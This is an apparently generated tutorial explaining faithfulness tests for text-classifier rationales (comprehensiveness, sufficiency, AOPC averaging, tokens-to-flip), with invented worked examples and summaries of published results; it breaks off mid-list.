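# Testing whether a rationale is faithful: comprehensiveness, sufficiency, tokens-to-flip and leave-one-out

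## What the tests measure and what they need

A text classifier assigns a piece of writing to one of a fixed set of classes. For example, it might label a film review "positive" or "negative", or a factual claim "supported" or "refuted". It works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and predicts the class to which it gives the highest probability. Most current classifiers are neural networks with millions of parameters, and people can't tell from reading those parameters why a particular review was labelled positive. Researchers have therefore built explanation methods that point to parts of the input instead. A rationale is the subset of an input's tokens offered as the reason for a prediction. Four tests, comprehensiveness, sufficiency, tokens-to-flip and leave-one-out, check whether the model relied on the tokens that a method picked. All four remove tokens from the text,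 run the model again and record what happens to the prediction.

Some methods produce a rationale directly, but more often a method produces importance scores, one number per token for how much it mattered. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, writes the scores for a text of $n$ tokens as $\mathbf{a} = (a_1, \dots, a_n)$ and groups the methods that produce them into families. Perturbation methods delete or mask a token and use the change in output as its score. Gradient methods calculate how sensitive the output is to small changes in the numbers that represent the token inside the network. LIME fits a simple, readable model to the classifier's behaviour around the input being explained, and Shapley methods average a token's contribution over many combinations of the other tokens. Attention weights, which set how much each position in the network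 draws on the others, have also served as scores.

Keeping the $k$ top-ranked tokens turns token scores into a rationale. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) describes this top-$k$ rule as the most common one. The paper also states the convention that every measurement uses the original class, which is the one the model predicts on the full input, even after the input changes. If the model classifies a full review as positive, every later measurement uses the probability of "positive", even if the model classifies the shortened text as negative.

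### Faithfulness and plausibility

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model relied on for a given prediction. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people, and researchers often measure it by how much the explanation overlaps with words that human annotators marked. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) shows why the two must be kept separate with the example of a judge who receives a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation of the forecast. The explanation highlights the defendant's earlier convictions, but the model relied on the home address. The judge finds the explanation reasonable and trusts the forecast. An explanation that highlighted the address would have been more useful to the judge, even though it would have seemed less reasonable. Jacovi and Goldberg think that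 a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in such a setting.

Less dramatic uses carry the same risk. Shanklin and colleagues mention a clinician who wants to know whether a diagnosis rests on medically relevant evidence, and a US lender that is legally required to tell rejected applicants the principal reasons for its decision. In both cases, someone treats the explanation as evidence about the model and acts on it.

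Asking people whether an explanation looks right therefore does not test its faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people who could judge faithfulness would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. They also rule out human-marked answers, because an annotator marks what should have led to the right answer, and an explanation method should work for the model's mistakes too.

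Human rationales can fail as accounts of a model. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (Carton, Rathore and Tan, 2020) applied the comprehensiveness and sufficiency tests to human rationales from six datasets and found that the rationales did not necessarily score well. In one example, an abusive Wikipedia comment contains two personal attacks, but the annotator marked only one. The marked words alone were enough for the model to classify the comment as an attack with full confidence. Removing them lowered its confidence by only 0.001, because the other attack was still there. The annotation gave a sensible reason for calling the comment abusive, but it didn't include everything the model could use.

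### Why a snippet seemed safe and a score did not

One way to get faithfulness is to build it in. Lei and colleagues proposed in 2016 to split the classifier in two: one component selects words from the text, and the other makes its prediction from the selected words alone. The two were hard to train together, because selecting a word is an all-or-nothing step that standard training methods cannot pass through smoothly. Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, therefore separated the training into three stages:

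1. Train an ordinary classifier on the full texts and use it only to obtain importance scores.
2. Convert the scores into snippets, either with a simple rule such as top-$k$ or by training an extractor to imitate the rule.
3. Train a new classifier that only ever sees the snippets.

The scores from the first stage need not be faithful, because the final classifier received only the snippet, which therefore contains every word that could have informed it. Jain and colleagues called this faithfulness by construction.

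Importance scores over a full input carry no such guarantee, because the classifier had the whole text and may have used any of it, including tokens with low scores. Attention weights also have a problem of their own. In the networks that Jain and colleagues discuss, the representation at each position may already contain information from all the others, so a high weight on "cast" could be due entirely to the neighbouring word "brilliant". Jain and colleagues consider it misleading to highlight the original words by these weights and present the result as an explanation. A list of scores is a claim about the model, and the main reason for testing is to check that claim.

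The built-in guarantee covers only what the predictor saw, though. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) gives the invented example of a favourable review of a film about the history of Iran. The reviewer is disappointed only that the film is so short. A two-part system wrongly classifies the review as negative because the word "Iran" was associated with negative reviews in its training data. Its selecting component has learned to imitate human annotators, who do not mark such words, so it passes only "disappointed" to the predicting component, which returns "negative". Changing "Iran" to "Hawaii" would make the prediction positive, but a reader of the rationale would have no reason to suspect this.

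A selector could even encode the label in its choice of words. In the simplest case, given in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (Yu et al., 2019), it selects the first word of the text if the label is 0 and the last word if it is 1. The predictor can then reach perfect accuracy by detecting which end the word came from, even though the one-word rationale doesn't explain the label.

Jacovi and Goldberg looked for traces of this in real systems by training a separate classifier on only the positions of the selected words. It predicted the 2016 design's decisions 59.7 per cent of the time on a two-class sentiment dataset, where guessing gives 50, and 41.4 per cent of the time on a four-class news dataset, where guessing gives 25. For the three-stage version, the figures were 52.2 and 35.4. These margins are modest, and informative words may well appear in different places in different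 classes anyway. Jacovi and Goldberg say the result does not prove that the predictors exploited the pattern. It does show that the design leaves the possibility open, which is enough to support the advice in their other paper to treat "inherent interpretability" as a claim that needs the same tests as any other.

### Where the two questions came from

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency grew out of attempts to train better classifiers. Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007), in *Using "Annotator Rationales" to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, had an annotator highlight the phrases in 1,800 film reviews that justified the verdict. From each review they made several "contrast examples", copies with one highlighted phrase deleted. A good classifier ought to be less sure of such a copy than of the original. They wrote this expectation into the training of a linear classifier, which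 scores a review $\mathbf{x}$ as $\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{x}$ with a vector of learned weights $\mathbf{w}$. For a positive review and its contrast example $\mathbf{v}$, the training procedure pushed the weights towards

$$\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{x} - \mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{v} \geq \mu,$$

where $\mu$ is the margin by which the original should come out ahead. With the largest training set, accuracy rose from 88.5 to 92.2 per cent. In this setting the human rationale was the given and the model had to fall in line with it. A faithfulness test holds the model fixed and puts the rationale in question.

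Four years later, Abedin, Ng and Khan (2011) did the reverse in *Learning Cause Identifiers from Annotator Rationales*. To identify the causes of aviation incidents from written reports, they added "residue examples", which kept a marked phrase and discarded everything else. Like the contrast examples, these were used for training. The later tests use the same two kinds of input, the text with its rationale removed and the rationale alone.

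Yu and colleagues turned the pair into conditions that a good rationale should meet. Write $X$ for the text, $Y$ for its label, $R$ for the rationale and $R^c$ for the words left over. Sufficiency demands that the rationale predict the label as well as the whole text does:

$$p(Y \mid R) = p(Y \mid X).$$

Comprehensiveness demands that the leftover words predict it markedly worse. With $H$ for entropy, the uncertainty that remains about the label, and $h$ for some constant,

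$$H(Y \mid R^c) \geq H(Y \mid R) + h.$$

They added a third condition, compactness, which limits the number of selected words and the number of separate pieces, because otherwise the entire text would pass as its own rationale. The trick with the first and last word shows why sufficiency and compactness are too weak by themselves. That rationale satisfies both but fails on comprehensiveness, because the leftover words still contain all the real evidence and the label can be predicted from them. Yu and colleagues enforced comprehensiveness by training an additional network to predict the label from the leftovers, while training the selector to make those predictions fail.

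DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) moved the two measures from training to testing with *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven datasets with human-marked rationales. They kept the names but applied them to a finished model and a single prediction. Comprehensiveness became the question "were all features needed to make a prediction selected?", and sufficiency became the question of whether the selection carries enough signal for the model to reach its decision. The change of setting matters because Yu and colleagues trained a network specifically to read the text left outside the rationale, whereas DeYoung and colleagues feed the fragments to the existing model, which may never have seen text with words removed. They applied the two measures to importance scores but not to two-part systems, whose rationales they regarded as "inherently faithful".

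DeYoung and colleagues also named two alternatives and noted that both need more computation. One, from Jain and Wallace, correlates the importance scores with leave-one-out effects. The other, from Serrano and Smith, counts how many important tokens must be removed before the prediction flips. For a single rationale, comprehensiveness and sufficiency take one extra run of the model each. Leave-one-out takes one run per token, and the film reviews in ERASER average 774 tokens. But comprehensiveness and sufficiency require someone to decide how many top-ranked tokens count as the rationale. DeYoung and colleagues used the average length of the human rationales in each dataset, so the scores depend partly on how much text people tend to highlight. Sun still describes the two measures in 2026 as the common way to assess the faithfulness of highlighted words.

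### A running example

Jacovi and Goldberg identify an assumption behind tests of this kind, though they do not necessarily endorse it. The assumption is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that each part contributes independently of the rest. The second half is very often false for language. For example, two words may duplicate each other, so that either can be removed with little loss as long as the other remains.

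An invented review has four tokens: A "brilliant", B "wonderful", C "cast" and D "slow". The table gives the probability of "positive" that an imaginary classifier outputs for every possible selection of these tokens. The classifier predicts "positive" at .50 or above and "negative" below that.

| Tokens kept | Text left | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|---|
| ABCD | brilliant wonderful cast slow | .90 |
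| BCD | wonderful cast slow | .88 |
| ACD | brilliant cast slow | .86 |
| ABD | brilliant wonderful slow | .82 |
| ABC | brilliant wonderful cast | .97 |
| AB | brilliant wonderful | .95 |
| AC | brilliant cast | .92 |
| AD | brilliant slow | .70 |
| BC | wonderful cast | .93 |
| BD | wonderful slow | .72 |
| CD | cast slow | .30 |
| A | brilliant | .85 |
| B | wonderful | .86 |
| C | cast | .45 |
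| D | slow | .15 |
| none | (empty) | .40 |

The classifier labels the full review positive, so "positive" is the original class. The bottom row shows the classifier's output when it is given no words.

Such a table would be too large to draw up for a real text. Each additional token doubles the number of rows, so a review of twenty tokens would need more than a million. Each test therefore uses only a few rows, and the tests differ in which rows they use.

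Comprehensiveness compares the top row with the row without the rationale and measures how far the probability of "positive" falls. Sufficiency compares the top row with the row containing only the rationale, and a small fall is good. Tokens-to-flip starts at the top row, removes tokens in order of importance and counts the removals until the probability first drops below .50. Leave-one-out uses the four rows with exactly one token missing to check whether the importance scores rank the tokens in the same order as the falls in probability.

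All four tests need a model that can be rerun on altered text and a way to remove tokens, but none needs a human annotation of the right answer. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency can assess a rationale that is only a set of tokens, without scores. Tokens-to-flip needs a complete ranking of the tokens but not the model's probabilities, because the predicted class is enough to detect a flip. Leave-one-out needs both the probabilities and a score or rank for every token, including those outside the rationale.

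## Computing comprehensiveness and sufficiency

To put comprehensiveness and sufficiency into formulas, write $x$ for the text, $r$ for the rationale, $x \setminus r$ for the text without the rationale, and $m(x)_j$ for the probability that the model $m$ gives to class $j$ on input $x$. DeYoung and colleagues define the scores as

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r)_j,$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = m(x)_j - m(r)_j,$$

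where $j$ is the original class. The calculation goes as follows:

1. Run the model on the full text. The class with the highest probability is $j$. Record its probability.
2. Take the rationale under test. If the explanation method produced importance scores, first turn them into a rationale, for example by keeping the top $k$ tokens.
3. Make two altered copies of the text, one without the rationale and one with nothing but the rationale.
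4. Run the model on each copy and record the probability of $j$, even if another class now has a higher one.
5. Subtract each of these probabilities from the one in step 1.

The model gives "positive" a probability of .90 for the invented review "brilliant wonderful cast slow". Removing the rationale {A, B}, "brilliant wonderful", leaves "cast slow" and lowers the probability to .30, so comprehensiveness is .90 − .30 = .60. The probability is .95 when the model is given only "brilliant wonderful", so sufficiency is .90 − .95 = −.05. For the shorter rationale {A}, "brilliant", the probability is .88 without the word and .85 with the word alone, so comprehensiveness is .90 − .88 = .02 and sufficiency is .90 − .85 = .05.

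Holding the class fixed in step 4 is essential. Suppose removing the rationale changes a model's prediction from "positive" with 90 per cent probability to "negative" with 90 per cent probability. Comparing the highest probability before and after would show no change, even though the rationale decided the outcome.

In step 3, "removing" a token can mean deleting it or replacing it with a mask symbol, and this choice of removal operator affects the scores. Importance scores rank the tokens, but the model should receive the remaining tokens in their original order. The Python library ferret, which produces and evaluates explanations, sorts the selected tokens back into their original order before running the model on them.

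### Opposite directions and negative scores

Both scores measure a drop in the same probability. A good rationale should produce a large drop when it is removed and a small drop when it is the only text kept, so high comprehensiveness is good but high sufficiency is bad. The name "sufficiency" can therefore mislead. For example, {D}, "slow", has a sufficiency score of .75, which means that "slow" is far from sufficient for a positive verdict. Some later variants subtract the sufficiency drop from 1 so that higher is better for both scores, and anyone comparing figures from different papers should check the direction first.

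Either score can be negative. Negative comprehensiveness means that removing the rationale made the model more confident, which DeYoung and colleagues call counterintuitive if the rationale was the reason for the prediction. In the example, removing "slow" raises the probability of "positive" from .90 to .97, so {D} has a comprehensiveness of −.07. The model used the word as evidence against the class it predicted. A method can select such a word if it ranks tokens by the size of their influence and ignores its direction. For methods that separate evidence for a class from evidence against it, ferret has a setting that includes only tokens with positive scores in the rationale.

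Negative sufficiency means that the model is more confident on the rationale alone than on the full text. {A, B} has a negative score because it keeps only the praise and leaves out "slow". Whether −.05 is better than 0 depends on what the rationale is for. If it only has to contain enough support for the class, a negative score is no fault. But if it should account for the model's actual confidence, it needs to include "slow", which explains why that confidence was no higher than .90. The settings in ferret are inconsistent on this point, since they mark lower sufficiency as better, with a minimum of −1, but give 0 as the best value. Ranking methods by the lowest sufficiency score favours rationales that leave out evidence against the class.

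The probability on the full text also limits both scores. Since the other probability must lie between 0 and 1, each score lies between $m(x)_j - 1$ and $m(x)_j$, or between −.10 and .90 in the example. If the probability on the full text is .55, comprehensiveness cannot reach .60, however good the rationale is. This is one reason for using normalised versions of the scores.

A longer rationale does not always have higher comprehensiveness. If the rationale is the entire review, removing it leaves an empty text, for which the model returns .40, so comprehensiveness is .50. That is lower than the .60 of {A, B} and the .75 of {A, B, C}, whose removal leaves only "slow". The whole text has a sufficiency of 0, since the two outputs being compared are the same.

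### The same drop, measured on complementary parts

The two formulas are more closely related than their names suggest. Write $r^c$ for the complement of the rationale, meaning all the tokens outside it. Removing the rationale leaves exactly these tokens, so $x \setminus r = r^c$, and

$$\text{comprehensiveness}(r) = m(x)_j - m(r^c)_j = \text{sufficiency}(r^c).$$

The comprehensiveness of a rationale equals the sufficiency score of its complement, the tokens the rationale leaves out. In the example, the comprehensiveness of {A, B} and the sufficiency score of {C, D} are both .60. Likewise, the sufficiency score of {A, B} and the comprehensiveness of {C, D} are both −.05. This follows from the definitions, as long as both calculations remove tokens in the same way.

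So a rationale does well on both tests when the model can reach its decision from the selected tokens and cannot reach it from the rest. The two inputs can differ greatly in length. If the rationale is 8 tokens from a film review of 774, the comprehensiveness test runs the model on the other 766, which still read much like a review, while the sufficiency test runs it on the 8 tokens without their context. A poor sufficiency score may therefore reflect the strangeness of the fragment as well as a lack of evidence in it. When the rationale covers half the text, both tests use fragments of the same length.

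### Reading the two scores together

Carton and colleagues treat comprehensiveness as a measure of necessity, so the two metrics together test whether a rationale is necessary for the prediction and whether it is sufficient. A rationale can be either one without the other. The four-token review has no clear case of a rationale that is necessary but insufficient, so the table includes one from a second invented review, "not bad". Its classifier gives "positive" a probability of .85 on the full text, .10 on "bad" alone and .35 on "not" alone.

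| Rationale | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| "brilliant wonderful" | .60 (good) | −.05 (good) | Enough for the decision, and little support remains without it |
| "brilliant" | .02 (poor) | .05 (good) | Enough for the decision, but other words can replace it |
| "not", in "not bad" | .75 (good) | .50 (poor) | Needed for the decision, but only works with another word |
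| "slow" | −.07 (poor) | .75 (poor) | Not a reason for this decision |

Removing "brilliant" gives a comprehensiveness of only .02 because "wonderful" is still there, so the low score does not show that the model did not use "brilliant". The half-annotated Wikipedia comment had the same pattern. Such a rationale is a true but incomplete account of the evidence. It may be enough for a reader who wants one good reason for the verdict, but it would mislead someone who wants to know which edits would change the verdict, because deleting "brilliant" changes almost nothing.

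"Not" has the reverse problem. The prediction falls to .10 without it, but the word doesn't express praise on its own. A method that highlights only "not" has found just one of the two words that express praise together. Adding "bad" to the rationale would bring sufficiency to 0.

Poor scores on both tests are usually a sign that the method picked the wrong tokens, but not always. If a review contained both "not bad" and "brilliant", the model may well have used the word "not", yet that word could fail both tests. Without "not", "brilliant" would still support the positive verdict, and "not" alone would support nothing. Both tests remove or keep the rationale as a single block, so they can miss a token whose effect depends on which other tokens are present.

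The formulas also don't define a threshold between good and poor scores. The table labels .60 "good" and .08 "poor" based on the size of the gaps in an example that was built to have large ones.

### Turning importance scores into a rationale

For a method that scores every token, the result depends on how many tokens go into the rationale. With $k = 1$ in the running example, a method that ranks "cast" first gets a comprehensiveness of .08, and one that ranks "brilliant" first gets .02. "Cast" scores higher because nothing else in the review duplicates it, even though the model's probability is only .45 when "cast" is the only input. With $k = 2$, a method that selects "brilliant" and "wonderful" gets .60, more than any other pair.

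DeYoung and colleagues based $k$ on the lengths of human rationales, which vary widely. In the training data, annotators marked about 27 per cent of the text in e-SNLI, a dataset of short sentence pairs, but 9 per cent in film reviews and just over 1 per cent in reports on medical trials.

The instructions to the annotators affect $k$ as much as the kind of text does. Most of the film review annotations were not meant to be complete, so DeYoung and colleagues hired people to mark all the evidence in some of the reviews. The marked words made up 7.5 per cent of a review in the ordinary validation set and 19.1 per cent in the 50 validation reviews with exhaustive annotation. A $k$ based on the exhaustive annotations would be more than twice as large for the same model and importance scores.

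Zaman and Belinkov (2022) point to two further difficulties in *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods*. Many datasets have no human rationales on which to base $k$. The value of $k$ also changes from one dataset to the next, which changes what the score means. For example, it is hard to say whether .20 on one dataset is better than .15 on another when the model lost 4 tokens in one case and 70 in the other.

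### Averaging over several lengths

DeYoung and colleagues addressed this by calculating the scores at several lengths and averaging them. They took the idea from work on image classifiers by Samek and colleagues, who ranked the regions of an image by importance, removed them in that order and recorded how the output changed. When the probability of the original class is plotted against the amount removed, a good ranking makes the curve fall early, leaving a large area between the curve and its starting level. The measure is therefore called the "area over the perturbation curve", or AOPC.

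For text, DeYoung and colleagues form five nested rationales from the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of tokens, cut-offs they call bins. Using percentages scales the rationale to the length of the text and requires no human annotation. Computing both scores takes eleven model runs, one on the full text and five for each score.

The five cut-offs are unevenly spaced but weighted equally, so the result is not quite an area. Rationales of at most a tenth of the text account for three fifths of the average. A method therefore gains more from getting its first few tokens right than it would if the cut-offs were evenly spaced.

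The running example has only four tokens, too few for these percentages, so the table illustrates the principle with rationales of one, two and three tokens. It gives the scores at each length for three rankings of the tokens, and the average over all 24 possible rankings.

| Ranking | Comprehensiveness at 1, 2, 3 tokens | Average | Sufficiency at 1, 2, 3 tokens | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | .02, .60, .75 | .46 | .05, −.05, −.07 | −.02 |
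| A, C, B, D | .02, .18, .75 | .32 | .05, −.02, −.07 | −.01 |
| D, C, B, A | −.07, −.05, .05 | −.02 | .75, .60, .02 | .46 |
| All rankings | .02, .15, .32 | .16 | .32, .15, .02 | .16 |

Moving "wonderful" from second to third place lowers comprehensiveness a good deal but barely changes sufficiency. Once "brilliant" is in the rationale, the model already has enough to make its prediction, so the order of the words after it has little effect on sufficiency. It affects comprehensiveness more because the prediction holds until both words of praise are removed.

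Reversing a ranking swaps its average comprehensiveness and average sufficiency, as the rows for A, B, C, D and D, C, B, A show. This follows from the complement identity, because the top token of one ranking is what remains after removing the top three of the other. The swap works here because the lengths are symmetrical around half the text. ERASER's cut-offs stop at 50 per cent, so reversing a ranking does not swap its two ERASER averages.

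### A random ranking as the point of reference

The bottom row of the table is a random baseline, the score for a random choice or ordering of tokens with the same model. Removing any words from a text tends to change the output, and some models are more sensitive to this than others. A drop therefore supports an explanation only if it differs from the drop that the same number of random tokens would cause.

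The single word "brilliant" has a comprehensiveness of .02, which after rounding equals the average for a random token. Its sufficiency of .05 is much better than the random average of .32. For a one-token rationale, then, only the sufficiency test gives a reason to prefer "brilliant" to a random guess, and that reason is strong.

With four tokens, one can go through every ranking, but longer texts have far too many. DeYoung and colleagues therefore gave the tokens random scores, computed the AOPC measures from them as usual, and averaged the results over ten runs. They included this random baseline because both measures depend on the underlying model.

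### Dividing by five or by six

Published AOPC figures do not all follow the same formula. With $\mathcal{B}$ for the set of bins and $r_k$ for the tokens up to and including bin $k$, ERASER's version of comprehensiveness is

$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{B}| + 1} \sum_{k=0}^{|\mathcal{B}|} \left( m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r_k)_j \right).$$

The sum starts at $k = 0$, so there are six terms for five bins. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (Chan, Kong and Liang, 2022) uses the same five percentages "as in the original paper" but sums five terms and divides by five.

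The extra term is harmless for comprehensiveness. At $k = 0$ no tokens have been removed, so the drop is 0 and ERASER's average is five sixths of what Chan and colleagues would get. A published score of .437 under ERASER's formula corresponds to about .524 under theirs.

For sufficiency, DeYoung and colleagues say only that the definition is analogous, and they do not specify what the model receives at $k = 0$. Read literally, the formula keeps none of the tokens, so the extra term is the drop from the full text to an empty one, which is .50 in the running example. The term could also be 0, as it is for comprehensiveness. Either way, the term is the same for every explanation of a given prediction, so it changes the published number but not which method scores better on a given model and dataset.

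In short texts, different cut-offs can also select the same tokens. In a sentence pair of 16 tokens, 1 per cent is 0.16 of a token and 5 per cent is 0.8. If an implementation rounds every fraction up, both cut-offs select the same single token, and an ordinary average counts it twice. ferret skips a rationale that is identical to the one before it and takes a plain average of the rest, with no extra term.

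The effect is most extreme in the four-token review. If we rank the tokens A, B, C, D and round up, the first four cut-offs all select {A}, and the 50 per cent cut-off selects {A, B}.

| Way of averaging | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Six terms, with a zero for the extra term | .113 | .025 |
| Six terms, with the empty text as the extra term in sufficiency | .113 | .108 |
| Five terms | .136 | .030 |
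| Each distinct rationale once | .310 | .000 |

Comprehensiveness nearly triples across the rows, although the model, the ranking and the percentages stay the same. On long documents, the five cut-offs select different numbers of tokens, so skipping repeats has no effect and only the extra term still changes the score. On short texts, skipping repeats gives the shortest rationales less weight and longer ones more, which could change which of two closely scored methods ranks higher. An AOPC figure for short texts therefore means little unless the divisor, the rounding rule and the treatment of repeats are also reported.

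### ERASER's results

DeYoung and colleagues applied the AOPC measures to importance scores from attention weights, simple gradients and LIME. Six of their seven datasets cover sentiment in film reviews, fact-checking (FEVER), reading comprehension (MultiRC), yes/no questions about Wikipedia passages (BoolQ), commonsense multiple-choice questions (CoS-E) and the results of medical trials (Evidence Inference). In the seventh, e-SNLI, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

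For each dataset, the team trained one classifier and explained its predictions in all three ways, so differences within a row of the next table come from the explanations, not the model. Five of the classifiers used BERT, a pretrained language network. The texts in BoolQ and Evidence Inference run to thousands of tokens, which was too long for the team to process with BERT, so those classifiers used GloVe, an older set of fixed word vectors.

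Each cell gives comprehensiveness first (higher is better) and sufficiency second (lower is better).

| Dataset | Attention | Gradient | LIME | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | .129 / .097 | .142 / .112 | .187 / .093 | .058 / .330 |
| FEVER | .037 / .122 | .059 / .136 | .212 / .014 | .034 / .122 |
| MultiRC | .036 / .052 | .077 / .064 | .213 / −.079 | .029 / .081 |
| CoS-E | .080 / .217 | .124 / .226 | .223 / .143 | .072 / .224 |
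| e-SNLI | .105 / .583 | .180 / .472 | .437 / .389 | .081 / .487 |
| BoolQ | .010 / .022 | .024 / .031 | .028 / −.154 | .000 / .005 |
| Evidence Inference | −.002 / −.023 | .046 / −.138 | .006 / −.128 | −.001 / −.026 |

LIME had the best scores on both measures on every dataset except Evidence Inference, where gradients did slightly better. LIME may have led partly because it works like the tests themselves, by running the model on altered copies of the text.

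On FEVER, attention's comprehensiveness of .037 is barely above the .034 for random scores, and its sufficiency is the same as theirs. The table gives averages over the ten random runs but not their spread, so the .003 gap is not evidence that attention does better. On film reviews, all three methods have sufficiency scores around .10, compared with .330 for random selection, so the words they select preserve the verdict much better than randomly chosen words do.

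On e-SNLI, LIME's sufficiency of .389 is the best of the four and beats the random baseline of .487, but it is still a large drop. This is probably partly because the sentence pairs average only 16 tokens. Most of the cut-offs therefore leave only a few words, and a model that has to compare two sentences can do little with a fragment of one. Attention's top-ranked tokens preserved the prediction less well than random ones, with a sufficiency of .583. Its comprehensiveness was nevertheless slightly better than the baseline's, at .105 against .081, so the two tests give opposite rankings of attention and random selection for the same attention scores on the same model.

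DeYoung and colleagues also measured plausibility, using the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 when a method scores every token that people marked higher than every unmarked one. Attention scores matched the human rationales best on five of the seven datasets, but of the three methods, attention had the lowest comprehensiveness on all seven. The researchers took this as support for earlier findings that attention can give plausible explanations that are not faithful.

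The contrast looks largest on Evidence Inference. Attention scored .506 there for agreement with people, against .016 for gradients and .014 for LIME, yet removing attention's top tokens had practically no effect on the prediction. But that classifier was poor, with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect) of .429. DeYoung and colleagues note that weak models tend to show only marginal differences on the two faithfulness measures, so the near-zero comprehensiveness is weak evidence against attention in particular. The film reviews provide better evidence because the classifier there had an F1 score of .970. Attention again agreed more closely with people than LIME did (.417 against .280) and again had lower comprehensiveness (.129 against .187). Their sufficiency scores were almost equal.

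## Counting how many tokens must go before the prediction flips

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency measure how far a probability moves when part of the text is missing. Tokens-to-flip ignores the size of the movement and counts removals until the model predicts a different class:

1. Run the model on the full text and note the class it predicts.
2. Rank all the tokens by importance, highest first.
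3. Remove the top token and run the model on the rest.
4. Go on removing tokens in order, without putting any back, until the predicted class changes.
5. Report the number of tokens removed, or divide it by the length of the text to get a fraction.

A low count is good, because a faithful ranking should put the tokens that support the decision at the top. The model runs once for each removal, so a poor ranking takes longer to test than a good one.

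The table shows the procedure for three rankings of the tokens in an invented review, "brilliant wonderful cast slow" (labelled A, B, C and D in that order). The classifier predicts "positive" at .50 or above.

| Ranking | Probability of "positive" after each removal | Tokens to flip | Fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | .88, .30 | 2 | .50 |
| C, B, A, D | .82, .70, .15 | 3 | .75 |
| D, C, B, A | .97, .95, .85, .40 | 4 | 1.00 |

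This classifier predicts "positive" as long as either "brilliant" or "wonderful" remains, so the prediction flips only once both are removed. Of the 24 possible rankings, 4 produce a flip after two removals, 8 after three and 12 after four. A random ranking therefore needs 3.33 removals on average, or .83 of the tokens. The .75 for C, B, A, D is only a little better than chance.

The count ignores the order of the tokens removed to reach the flip and the order of those that remain. If the prediction flips only once A and B are both removed, the rankings A, B, C, D and B, A, D, C both give a count of two.

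### The smallest set that flips the decision

The number of tokens removed along a ranking before the prediction flips can exceed the size of the smallest set whose removal flips it. In the example, the smallest set is {A, B}, since removing any single token leaves the prediction positive. The prediction flips after two removals with the ranking A, B, C, D, but after three with C, B, A, D, because C ("cast") is removed first.

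The count cannot be lower than the size of the smallest set of tokens whose removal flips the prediction. A low count is therefore firm evidence that the prediction depended on a few highly ranked tokens. A high count is harder to interpret, because the ranking may be poor or the text may repeat its evidence so often that removing any small set would not flip the prediction.

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, describe a conclusive test, which is to try every possible subset, find the smallest one whose removal changes the decision, and check whether the ranking needed more removals. A text of ordinary length has far too many subsets to search, so they compared several rankings of the same text instead. If another ranking repeatedly flips the decision with fewer removals, the ranking under test has missed a smaller set. This comparison can expose a poor ranking, but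 it cannot prove that even the best ranking tested flips the decision with the fewest possible removals.

### Nguyen's switching point

A year earlier, *Comparing Automatic and Human Evaluation of Local Explanations for Text Classification* (Nguyen, 2018) had used the fraction of words deleted before the prediction flips, calling it the "switching point". The measure appealed partly because it works even when the classifier's probabilities aren't available.

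Nguyen tested the measure on film reviews and on newsgroup posts about Christianity or atheism, using two classifiers for each. One was a small neural network, and the other was a logistic regression, a linear model that adds up a weighted contribution from each word. The linear model's weights give the true ranking of the words, so the measure can be checked against that ranking. The table gives the average fraction of words deleted before the class changed. "Word omission" ranks words by how much the probability falls when each is deleted on its own, which gives the true ranking for the linear model.

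| Ranking | Films, linear | Films, network | Newsgroups, linear | Newsgroups, network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | .659 | .684 | .862 | .888 |
| LIME, 500 samples | .175 | .197 | .439 | .533 |
| LIME, 5,000 samples | .047 | .066 | .190 | .259 |
| Word omission | .045 | .064 | .160 | .266 |
| Gradient | – | .064 | – | .223 |

The test gives sensible results for the two linear models, where the true ranking is known. That ranking has the lowest score, and LIME's score approaches it as LIME draws more samples. The scores also depend heavily on the task. With the network and the gradient ranking, 6 per cent of the words had to be removed from a film review to flip the prediction, compared with 22 per cent from a newsgroup post. Nguyen suggests that a few strong words can determine a review's sentiment, while the evidence for a topic is spread over more of the text.

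Nguyen also calculated an AOPC score, the average fall in probability over the first ten deleted words. For the network on newsgroup posts, word omission and the gradient ranking had nearly the same AOPC, at .1422 and .1418, but their switching points differed more, at .266 and .223. A likely reason is that AOPC stopped at ten words, while many posts needed more deletions before the class changed. The switching point therefore also reflected how well the two methods ranked words below the top ten.

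### Serrano and Smith's test of attention

Serrano and Smith tested whether attention weights rank the parts of a text by their importance to the decision. They trained classifiers to sort Yahoo questions into ten topics and to predict the ratings of reviews from IMDB, Amazon and Yelp. They then set selected attention weights to zero instead of deleting words, rescaled the remaining weights to add up to 1, and reran the last part of the network. Without the rescaling, the network's representation of the document would have shrunk towards zero in a way that never happened in training.

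This makes their test narrower than one that deletes words, because setting a word's weight to zero doesn't remove information that other positions may already have picked up from it. The results show how well attention ranks the network's internal representations, which may differ from how well it ranks the words a reader would see highlighted.

Serrano and Smith first removed a single weight. In the models that attend to whole sentences, removing the sentence with the highest weight changed the decision for only about 9 to 14 per cent of texts, even though these models typically had ten or fewer sentences to attend to. They think this is partly because evidence is repeated. For example, several sentences in a question about sport may each be enough to identify its topic.

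They then removed weights from the top of a ranking until the decision changed, and compared four rankings:

- the attention weights themselves
- a random order
- the gradient of the decision with respect to each attention weight, which measures how sensitive the decision is to that weight
- the gradient multiplied by the attention weight

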